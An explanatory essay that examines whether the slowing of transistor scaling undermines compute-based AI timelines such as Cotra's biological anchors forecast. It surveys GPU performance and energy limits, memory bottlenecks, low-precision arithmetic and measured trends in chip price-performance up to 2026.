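# The end of Moore's law as an objection to compute-based AI timelines

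## The objection and the forecast it is aimed at

A compute-based timeline forecasts when advanced AI will arrive by estimating when the computation assumed necessary to train it will become affordable. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to fit data, and it takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Forecasters measure that arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on non-integer numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Someone who thinks a far more capable system needs 10³³ FLOP can estimate the year when training it will become affordable from how fast computing gets cheaper and how fast budgets grow.

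A common objection to this method is that computing will stop getting cheaper once manufacturers can no longer shrink transistors, the tiny switches inside chips, and that the forecast dates will then move later. Shrinking transistors was the main reason computing became cheaper for half a century, and it cannot continue forever. Critics usually aim this objection at a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy.

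### Three trends under one name

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, later of Intel, published the original version in 1965. According to *The End of Moore's Law* (Brooks, 2017), he had only four data points, for 1962 to 1965, over which the number of components on a chip doubled yearly from 8 to 64. He correctly projected that this pace would continue for another ten years. The doubling period then lengthened to two years or slightly more.

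To fit twice as many components into the same area, a manufacturer has to shrink each one to about 71% of its previous width. Between 1971 and 2017, repeated shrinking reduced the smallest features from 10 micrometres to 10 nanometres. Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, declared Moore's law over because a 5-nanometre feature is only about 20 silicon atoms wide, and quantum effects start to dominate below that size. His atom count makes the end seem somewhat nearer than it is, because "5 nanometre" is now a trade label and the features on such chips are larger.

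Dennard scaling is a separate regularity, which the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues described in 1974. A smaller transistor uses proportionally less power, so a square millimetre of chip can hold more of them without running hotter. While this held, designers could make processors faster with every generation. It failed in the mid-2000s, when leaking current kept them from lowering voltages further. Transistor counts kept rising, but processor speed fell below its earlier trend around 2005, as Heim shows in *Transformative AI and Compute*. Manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip instead.

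Forecasters need price-performance, the amount of computing per dollar. One can measure it as FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price, or as FLOP per dollar over a chip's life, which also depends on running costs, how long the chip stays in use and how much of its peak speed it reaches in practice. Cotra used FLOP per dollar and approximated lifetime cost with rental prices. Her reference chip, Nvidia's V100, rented for about $1 an hour. It peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s, and she assumed it would average a third of that, which gives roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

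People confuse the three because they rose together for decades. Smaller transistors were also faster, cooler and cheaper, and "Moore's law" became the popular name for all these improvements. Brooks criticizes a well-known chart of calculations per second per dollar across several generations of computing machinery, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil began and the investor Steve Jurvetson updated. Its last points are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple operations at the same time. Brooks calls it "a bit of a sleight of hand" to switch from transistor counts to this measure, and then to a different kind of chip.

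This is a fair point about what Moore's law means. But AI forecasters have good reason to prefer the chart's measure, because a training budget buys arithmetic, not transistors. Arithmetic can get cheaper even if transistors don't change. AI developers use accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as data-centre GPUs or Google's TPU. Designers can rearrange such a chip so that less of its work goes into moving data. They can also lower its numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Going from 16 bits (FP16) to 8 (FP8) roughly doubles the operations per second. Heim concludes that performance can improve much faster than transistor counts indicate.

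### How Cotra's model works

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. Her model combines an estimate of the computation required with a projection of how much computation a developer could afford.

For the requirement she starts from the human brain. She supposes that a transformative model would perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. That is ten times her central estimate for the brain itself, a margin for the cruder designs of 2020. She then computes

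training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

where F is the FLOP per subjective second and P the number of parameters, around 3 × 10¹⁴. K and α are constants from experiments on how much data larger networks need. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For predicting the next word H may be a second. For running a company it could be years, and Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty.

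Three of her six "anchors" use this formula with short, medium and long horizons. A fourth uses it with a far smaller number of parameters, taken from the size of the human genome, and the other two count biological computation directly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, gives the medians and weights in its walk-through of the report:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
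|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | H up to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 65% for the three horizons together |
| Neural network, medium horizon | H up to a million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
| Neural network, long horizon | H up to a billion seconds | 10³⁷ | |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
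| Evolution | All neural computation since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the chance that every anchor is too low. The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, a factor of ten trillion.

The other half of the model is a product of three terms:

affordable effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If researchers learn to get the same result with half the computation, each FLOP counts as two. Cotra gives every term a starting value, a doubling time (the years a quantity takes to double or, for a price, to halve) and a limit.

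She assumed that hardware would provide 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, doubling every 2.5 years up to a ceiling of 10²⁴. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this figure would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which itself grows at 3% a year. She based the cap on past megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP spread over five years, and Apollo cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a total reduction of one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.

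The medium-horizon anchor, for example, requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. In 2025, a billion dollars at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the requirement is 75 million times larger, or about 26 doublings away. Hardware contributes 0.4 doublings a year, spending 0.5 and algorithms about 0.4, so the gap closes in about twenty years, or slightly longer because spending nears its cap in the early 2040s. Combining all the anchors, Cotra estimated a probability of about 8% that the computation would be affordable by 2030, a little under half by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

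Cheaper hardware supplies a bit under a third of the growth while budgets are rising fast, and nearly half after they reach the cap. An objection about hardware is therefore strongest against the later part of the forecast.

### What the forecast already concedes

Cotra's ceiling of 10²⁴ is 2.5 million times the starting value of 4 × 10¹⁷. Reaching it takes about 21 doublings, which at 2.5 years each would last 53 years, until roughly 2078. The curve in her model flattens as it approaches the limit, so the full gain arrives even later. A reader who has heard that transistors have little room left to improve may well suppose that she simply extended Moore's law to the 2070s.

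She did not. Her case for the next twenty years or so is an itemised list, which Heim sets out, of gains that multiply to about 144:

- a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, the only item that is Moore's law in the traditional sense
- a factor of 6 from designing chips for deep learning
- a factor of 2 because chip makers can spread research costs over longer production runs once designs change more slowly
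- a factor of 2 because buyers can spread the purchase price over more years of use
- a factor of 2 from economies of scale, specialisation and closer optimisation.

The factor of 6 is the product of a factor of about 3 from moving data more efficiently and a factor of 2 from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

Doubling every two years for twenty years would multiply transistor counts by about 1,000. Cotra assumed only a 3-fold gain from transistors. Removing even that gain leaves a 48-fold improvement and, at her forecast rate of progress, delays hardware by about four years. On this account, hardware gets better for a while and then gets cheaper. The savings on research costs and purchase price depend on progress slowing, because nobody keeps a chip for long if next year's is twice as good.

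The list is nearly enough to support Cotra's rate. Halving every 2.5 years for twenty years gives a factor of 256, and the list's factor of 144 is less than one doubling short of that. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a plain-language review of the report. The list would raise that to 1.4 × 10¹⁹, and her ceiling is still some 70,000 times higher. The list therefore covers about two of the seven orders of magnitude between 2020 and the ceiling. She filled the rest with improvements that nobody has yet foreseen and with possible new kinds of hardware: optical computing first, then three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing.

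The 2.5-year halving time was a judgement call. Prices had recently been halving only every three to four years, and Cotra thought this probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. She chose the faster rate because the older, quicker trend had lasted much longer, through more than one change of technology, and because Nvidia's new A100 looked like a large improvement on the V100.

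Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects Cotra's comments on the weakness of her hardware forecast. Of all her numbers, Cotra considered the hardware prices "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had read none of the industry's technical forecasts and spoken to no hardware experts. The forecast seemed solid to her until about 2040 and murky afterwards. She meant that an expert could probably correct her on hardware, whereas nobody could look up the right horizon length. She did not mean that hardware was the most uncertain part of the model, since the compute requirement spans far more orders of magnitude.

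### The objection in four premises

Critics seldom state the argument in full. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. Transistor scaling is ending.
2. Price-performance depends on transistor scaling.
3. The training computation that developers can afford depends on price-performance.
4. Developers will not reach the computation needed for transformative AI before the improvement stops.

If all four hold, Cotra's dates are too early. Each can fail on its own, and few of the people cited for the objection defend all four.

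Brooks argues most clearly that scaling is ending, but he expects the end to bring "a golden new era of computer architecture", in which designers can try ideas that were pointless while ordinary processors kept steadily improving. That counts against the link between transistors and price-performance. Brian, a blogger, goes further and says that most hardware gains in machine learning had nothing to do with transistor density. He argued in 2023 that AI progress was slowing down because designers had already used up the easy gains from specialised chips and the software that drives them.

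Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose arguments Hadshar also compiles, defended the link better. One team described a future in which manufacturing hits physical limits, there is no more work that GPUs can usefully split up, and no new technology takes over. Jacob Cannell and Tim Dettmers make the technical arguments about how much room for improvement remains, Cannell from physics and Dettmers from chip engineering.

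The price of computation determines how much a given budget can buy, but Cotra's forecast depends only partly on that price, because increased spending and algorithmic progress can make up for stagnant chips for as long as they continue. *Slowdown After 2028*, a more recent forecast, projects that training computation grows 3.55-fold a year while funding rises, but only 1.4-fold once funding stops growing and price-performance is the only source of growth. At the slower rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase projected for 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years, and even that assumes that chips keep improving. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* also depends on hardware price-performance, which it combines with investment and algorithmic progress in the same way as Cotra's forecast, using a computation requirement derived from how language models improve with scale.

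The fourth premise is about timing, and it is easy to leave out. The blogger nostalgebraist, perhaps the best-known critic on this point, argued that Cotra's whole model amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's law continues. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) replies that AI now seems on track to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the law's end would hardly affect the arrival date.

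How much the end of Moore's law matters depends on how much compute transformative AI requires. The lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ FLOP is only 25 times what Cotra expected a developer to afford in 2025, and the spending growth she projected would close that gap in under ten years even if chips stayed at their 2025 price. The evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP is out of reach this century unless hardware improves almost to the limit she assumed.

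## What physics and chip engineering allow

Everyone in this debate accepts that transistors will eventually stop shrinking. They disagree about how soon that will happen and how much faster or cheaper chips can still get by other means.

### A forecast plateau for GPUs

The most explicit attempt to date the end is Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, which Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu wrote in 2022. They took 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and looked for the features that best explain peak speed on 32-bit numbers (FP32). Two features were enough. One is the number of cores, the small processors that work side by side on a GPU. The other is process size, the trade label such as "5 nanometre". Their fitted equation is

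log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

Doubling the cores makes a GPU about 1.9 times as fast. Halving the process size with the same number of cores makes it about 1.3 times as fast. Core count and process size together explain 95% of the variation in log speed, and core count alone explains 94%. Smaller transistors therefore seem to matter mostly because they make room for more cores.

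Hobbhahn and Besiroglu forecast GPU performance by extending past trends in process size and core count until each reached a limit. They drew the limit on process size from a range centred on 1.5 nanometres, with a floor near 0.7, which is less than two silicon atoms across. Once process size stops shrinking, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors in each. The lowest number of transistors per core was 600,000 among all GPUs in the data and about 2.4 million among those common in machine learning. They thought the limit probably lay between the two. Across 1,000 simulations, the median date was 2030 for the end of shrinking and 2033 for the end of core growth. After that, the forecast performance of the best GPUs stays at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FP32 FLOP/s.

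The dates are less reliable than the good fit suggests. Applying the same method to the median GPU instead of the best ones moves the two limits to 2034 and 2039 and raises the final speed to between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁵. Average GPUs can't end up faster than the best ones, so this result shows how much the forecast depends on the past growth rate, which differed only slightly, with a doubling every 2.34 years instead of every 2.69.

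The trade label that distorted Brooks's atom count is also a problem here. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates in a "3 nanometre" process at about 48 nanometres, so a label of 1.5 nanometres would not mean that engineers had run out of atoms. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu knew that the label was partly made up, but defended it because it had closely tracked the smallest real dimension of a transistor in the past.

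Their model leaves out tensor cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once), low numerical precision and chips with several layers of transistors. AI developers depend on the first two. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020, does about 35 trillion FP32 operations per second, roughly a third of the plateau's lowest speed. But the H100, a later data-centre GPU, uses its tensor cores to do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is already the top of the plateau's range, and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* puts the peak 4-bit speed of the newer Blackwell chips at three times their 8-bit speed. With that ratio, a chip that only matched the H100 at 8 bits would do about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 4 bits, six times the plateau's highest speed. A 4-bit operation is less useful than a 32-bit one, so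 this doesn't refute the forecast, but it does show that AI chips can exceed the plateau by using lower precision.

The paper's estimate of price-performance at the plateau is wrong. It assumes three years of use at constant prices and gives 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar. Three years is about 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10²² to 10²³ FLOP is roughly the lifetime total for a GPU running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the GPU costs $10,000, the figure per dollar is only 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹. The error makes the plateau look one or two orders of magnitude short of Cotra's ceiling of 10²⁴, when the real gap is five or six. Epoch AI had not corrected the error on its website by the start of 2026.

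### The energy limit

Chips also have to get rid of heat. If the energy per operation stops falling, a manufacturer that fits more transistors on a chip must leave many of them idle or pay for elaborate cooling. The cost of electricity would also set a minimum price for computing, even if the chips were free.

Ho and colleagues estimated where that floor lies for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. They split the energy of an operation into two parts:

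energy per FLOP = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per metre × voltage²)

Under Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, erasing one bit releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. A transistor needs ten to a few hundred times more energy to switch reliably. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which only about a tenth switch in a given cycle. The minimum is therefore about 30 transistor switching events per operation, and control circuits could raise that to 3,000.

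The second part is the energy needed to charge the wires. This is now the larger share, because transistors have kept shrinking since 2007 while the capacitance of a millimetre of wire has barely changed. The paper's central estimate, from repeatedly sampling a range of values for each quantity, is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule.

The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. A multiplier's circuitry grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. Adjusted for this difference in precision, the limit is about 200 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of 40 to 1,000 times.

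An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and five years of electricity at full power would have cost an American industrial customer about $3,000, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a dollar buys 36 million joules, which at the efficiency limit is enough for 10²² 16-bit operations, or 1.7 × 10²³ 4-bit ones, if the chip is free. The 16-bit figure is about 2,000 times what a dollar spent on an H100 and its electricity buys at full speed, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But Cotra's ceiling is higher still, and reaching it would take far cheaper electricity or a technology that Ho and colleagues exclude, such as reversible computing, which recovers the energy stored in a circuit instead of losing it as heat.

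Jacob Cannell is more pessimistic. In *Brain Efficiency* he estimates that the GPUs of 2021 were only one or two orders of magnitude from their practical thermodynamic limits, and probably closer to one. His argument is mostly about the energy needed to send signals along wires. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses the minimum energy for a reliable bit, about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, whenever a signal passes. A neural network the size of the brain might hold 10¹⁵ bits, and reading them once from memory chips 3 centimetres away would take 3,000 joules. Reading them 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, whereas Cannell puts the brain's total power use at about 10 watts. He expects transistor density to rise another hundredfold while energy efficiency improves less than tenfold.

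*My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* argues that physics allows much lower energy losses in chip wires. A wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to carry a bit reliably. Chips use around 500 millivolts because ordinary transistors need that much to switch, and it is simplest to run everything at the same voltage. Energy loss rises with the square of the voltage, so designers could in principle cut wire losses by a factor of several hundred thousand. They would have to put a microscopic voltage converter at every transistor or replace the transistor with another kind of switch. Researchers have demonstrated some of these devices in the laboratory, but according to the paper, factories are unlikely to make them by the billion soon.

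The reply seems right about the physics, but it barely changes a forecast for the next decade or two. Ho and colleagues assume chips that run at 0.1 to 0.6 volts, well above the voltage a wire needs, and the low end of their range is close to Cannell's figure.

### Getting data to the processors

*Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a December 2025 essay by Tim Dettmers, who developed widely used methods for running language models at low precision, draws a more immediate conclusion from the same problem. Dettmers argues that shrinking transistors makes arithmetic more efficient but does much less for moving data, which he says takes resources that grow with the square of the distance. This is why a processor's larger caches are slower than its small ones, although they use the same technology. Memory already takes up most of a modern chip's area. He thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip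 that does 10¹⁹ operations per second, but that it would be useless because data couldn't reach it fast enough.

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, considers language models running on a hypothetical 3-nanometre successor to the H100, twice as fast as the original. It estimates that arithmetic limits about 64% of the running time, the speed at which data arrive from memory limits another 26%, and short delays account for the other 10%. Moving the same design from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one would make the arithmetic 14.5 times faster but leave the memory traffic as slow as before, so the whole job would run only 2.9 times faster. Even if everything except the memory traffic took no time, the job would run only 3.8 times faster.

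Manufacturers have got around this without smaller transistors by placing stacks of fast memory right next to the processor. Dettmers counts that as one of a series of one-time improvements, including 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. He believes the series is now finished, and that better ways of connecting GPUs within racks and data centres will run out in 2026 or 2027.

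Dan Fu, a vice president at Together AI, which sells AI computing, answered him within days. Fu's main point, according to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), is that developers waste most of their chips' capacity. Chips often run at only about 20% of peak speed during large training runs, such as the one for the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3, and at less than 10% when models answer users' requests. Better software could therefore get several times more computation from the same chips.

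The unused capacity of current GPUs is a good answer to anyone who thinks progress must stop immediately. It is a weaker answer to Dettmers, because the arithmetic units are idle partly because they are waiting for data. Perfect utilization would give a one-time fivefold increase in training computation. Cotra had also assumed that chips would run at a third of their peak, so software could add at most a factor of three to her forecast. Together AI also has an obvious commercial interest in the view that GPU performance can still improve substantially.

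### Specialised chips and shorter numbers

Accelerators have improved faster than transistors partly because transistors slowed down. Brooks noted that new designs were pointless while ordinary processors kept improving, because the ordinary processors soon caught up. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how much faster a specialised chip had to be to be worthwhile. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (2019) gives their result for an application with a market of about 83,000 processors. The specialised chip had to be 100 times faster in 2000–2004, but only twice as fast by 2008–2013.

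Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split into a fast lane, for users whose tasks justify custom chips, and a slow lane, for everyone left on processors that hardly improve. Neural networks are one of the clearest cases for the fast lane, because they repeat the same few operations many times and the market is huge.

But designers can remove only so much waste. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of these, roughly 49,000, serve 16-bit arithmetic, and that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800. The tenfold difference comes from control circuits and other overheads. Designers can reduce these but not eliminate them, because a chip made only of multipliers would be useless.

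*Defying Moore* tests how far specialisation can go by simulating an accelerator, Galileo, on the old 12-nanometre process. One version had about the same peak speed as Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100, but it trained networks 2.2 times as fast on average, with six times the energy efficiency, because it kept its arithmetic units busier. Against the 5-nanometre H100, a larger version was only 1.1 times as fast in training, and it was slower on the language model tested. Better design made up for about two generations of transistors, but little more. The results come from simulations by the chip's designers, who are promoting it, so the real margin may be smaller.

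Lower precision has an even clearer limit. Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers and take less time to move, so each halving of the number of bits has roughly doubled the speed. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible because a number needs at least one bit.

Lost accuracy will probably end the move to shorter number formats before that. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, reports that its 4-bit format trains a large language model 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic does, and that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 stays within about 1% of its 8-bit accuracy when converted to 4 bits. It also reports that a rival 4-bit format needed 36% more training text to reach the same quality, so small details of the format already matter a lot at 4 bits. Below 4 bits, Dettmers expects that developers will be able to save memory only by slowing the arithmetic, or speed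 up the arithmetic only by using more memory.

Cotra's list of expected gains included the step from 16-bit to 8-bit precision but not the step from 8-bit to 4-bit. The step to 4-bit adds about one more doubling, or two and a half years of progress at her forecast rate.

### Whether transistors still get cheaper

In *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021), the blogger Veedrac made the most detailed case that transistors themselves could still improve. Veedrac argued that engineers could probably fit 20 to 100 times as many transistors per unit of area, though the higher figure depended on whether they could be stacked in layers. Veedrac also pointed out that owners could use less energy per operation by buying more chips and running them more slowly.

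Veedrac graded these claims in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, with mixed results. The industry's roadmap had delayed one target for smaller features from 2028 to 2033. The highest transistor density had risen only about 35% since the 5-nanometre generation. SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, had not shrunk in the revised version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and TSMC and Intel were promising a gain of less than 20% from the next generation. Veedrac admitted underestimating this problem and still considered stacked transistors "too speculative to judge". Yet accelerators had improved so much for other reasons that the effect of transistor density on their speed was "lost in the noise".

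Higher density lowers the cost per transistor only if density rises faster than the price of a silicon wafer. *Defying Moore* estimates both relative to the 12-nanometre process. The fourth column below multiplies the two estimates, and the last column gives the article's published cost per transistor.

| Process | Wafer price | Area per transistor | Price × area | Printed cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
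| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

According to the article's printed figures, the cost of a transistor fell just 4% between the 5- and 3-nanometre processes, but calculating it from the article's wafer prices and transistor densities gives a fall of 21%. Higher defect rates on newer processes might explain the difference. Both figures are estimates, based on scaling equations published in 2017, which stop at 7 nanometres, and a trade-press report from 2019, before anyone could buy a 5- or 3-nanometre chip. Combining the article's 24% rise in wafer price with the 35% density gain that Veedrac reports gives a fall of about 8%. A bit of SRAM, which didn't shrink, would have become 24% more expensive.

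Many of the people who comment on this question have a commercial interest in the answer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said for years that Moore's law is over, and Nvidia benefits if customers believe that progress now has to come from its designs rather than from cheaper transistors. TSMC and Intel sell the new manufacturing processes and benefit if customers believe the opposite. The designers of Galileo also have a reason to play down new processes, because they propose to compete using an old one.

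Transistors are probably still getting cheaper, but slowly. If a new generation arrives every three years, an 8% fall in price per generation would make them about 1.7 times cheaper after twenty years, and a 21% fall would make them nearly five times cheaper. Cotra's list includes a threefold gain from transistors over the same period, which is within this range if transistors keep shrinking for that long.

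## What chip prices and AI budgets show

The price of a transistor is only one influence on the price of computing. By most estimates, the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled every two to three years over the past twenty years. Estimates vary widely, from one and a half years to five, mainly because researchers measured different things.

### The measured trends

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) reports the slowest trend. It uses online prices for 352 GPUs from 2011 to early 2020, excludes the lowest 5% of prices as possible flukes, and tracks the lowest remaining price per FLOPS. At the rate it found, 32-bit arithmetic would take 17 years to become ten times cheaper. Sixteen-bit fused multiply-adds, the combined operations that tensor cores perform, would take five years, but that figure covers only 2015 to 2020, and the arrival of tensor cores accounts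 for roughly half of the gain in that period.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu got a result much closer to Cotra's assumption in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022). Across 470 GPUs, 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. It doubled faster, every 2.07 years, among the 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, but Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that researchers had moved to better GPUs as their budgets grew. Among the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, it doubled more slowly, every 2.95 years.

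Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 accelerators used for notable AI systems. Among the 33 with available prices, 32-bit FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, with a range of 1.6 to 2.9. Memory capacity and bandwidth (how fast data arrive from memory) doubled about every four years.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of Nvidia's chips. It covers 102 models released between 2007 and 2025. Speed doubled every 1.43 years at 16 bits and every 1.67 years at 32 bits. But launch prices rose by about 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew more slowly, by 41% a year at 16 bits and 31% at 32 bits. Memory capacity and bandwidth per dollar grew by only 8% to 9% a year, doubling every eight or nine years.

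All these studies except the first give a chip that hardly anyone bought the same weight as a best-seller. In 2026 Epoch AI published a series that weights 24 accelerators by what buyers spent on them in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Price-performance in this series grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then price-performance roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

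| Source | Chips | Price-performance measure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 352 GPUs, 2011–2020 | FP32 FLOP/s per dollar | 5.1 years |
| | | FP16 FLOP/s per dollar | 3.0 years |
| | | FP16 fused multiply-adds per second per dollar | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 FLOP/s per dollar | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 accelerators, 2010–2023 | FP32 FLOP per dollar | 2.1 years |
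| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16 FLOP/s per dollar | 2.0 years |
| | | FP32 FLOP/s per dollar | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 accelerators, 2023–2025, weighted by spending | Bit-operations per second per dollar | 1.7 years |

The last estimate depends somewhat on the fitting method. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year and a doubling time of two years.

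### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from how the studies treat numerical precision. Del Sozzo and colleagues draw a single 16-bit trend from early GPUs, which had to do 16-bit work on 32-bit circuits, to current ones with tensor cores. Their trend includes the arrival of 16-bit circuits in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, which together made chips roughly ten times faster. Epoch AI's earlier studies gave each number format its own trend, which left out most of that gain. The single trend better reflects what AI developers got for their money, but the separate trends are safer to extend into the future because the gain from introducing tensor cores can't be repeated.

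For its 2026 series, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits each operation uses. Halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves the result unchanged, which removes most of the effect of lower precision. But Nvidia's GB300, the best-selling chip of late 2025, is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its result is still higher at 4 bits. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed reduces the rise in the average sold chip's price-performance between early 2023 and late 2025 from 2.5-fold to about 2.1-fold.

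Prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia seldom publishes official prices for its data-centre GPUs, and big customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis because they found no reliable launch price. They also didn't adjust for inflation, so their results slightly understate progress. In another comparison, Epoch AI divides the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so its per-GPU prices include the networking and other equipment a buyer needs.

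Chip prices also include the seller's profit. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in Epoch AI's data, but Google designs the TPU for its own use, so the price is what it pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. According to NVIDIA, gross profit was 74.8% of its revenue in the quarter to October 2026, so making the products cost about a quarter of what customers paid. If competition forced Nvidia to sell at cost, price-performance would rise fourfold without any improvement in technology. Nvidia couldn't do that for long, because it also has to pay for research, but even a much smaller price cut would raise price-performance as much as a year or two of normal progress.

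All these studies use peak speed. Real training runs reach 20% to 70% of that speed, according to Epoch AI, and the percentage may fall if memory keeps improving more slowly than arithmetic. For a job limited entirely by memory bandwidth, the relevant trend would be the 8% annual growth in bandwidth per dollar.

Discussions of AI hardware often cite a much faster trend, "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's founder Jensen Huang. Huang originally described a 25-fold improvement every five years. In 2024 he claimed a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, comparing Nvidia's P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion operations per second, with the B200, at 20,000 trillion. But the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of four. Another factor of two comes from sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip half of the multiplications when enough of the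 numbers are zero. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold. The B200 also costs several times as much as the P100 did. Epoch AI's prices imply a gain per dollar of roughly 25- to 30-fold, or a doubling about every 1.7 years. Huang's rate would also be a poor forecast, since precision can't fall much further.

### Rising rents in 2026

Epoch AI's series ends in December 2025, and renting a GPU became more expensive in 2026. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reported that the cloud company Nebius would charge 17% to 21% more for four Nvidia GPU models from October. In mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes also reported that the newer B200 had reached $9.52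 an hour by the end of November.

At those rates, the B200 costs more per 16-bit operation than the H100. Nvidia lists the B200 at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 2.3 times the H100's speed, but it rents for 2.7 to 3.5 times as much. Customers may pay the premium for the B200's larger memory or for its 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 doesn't support.

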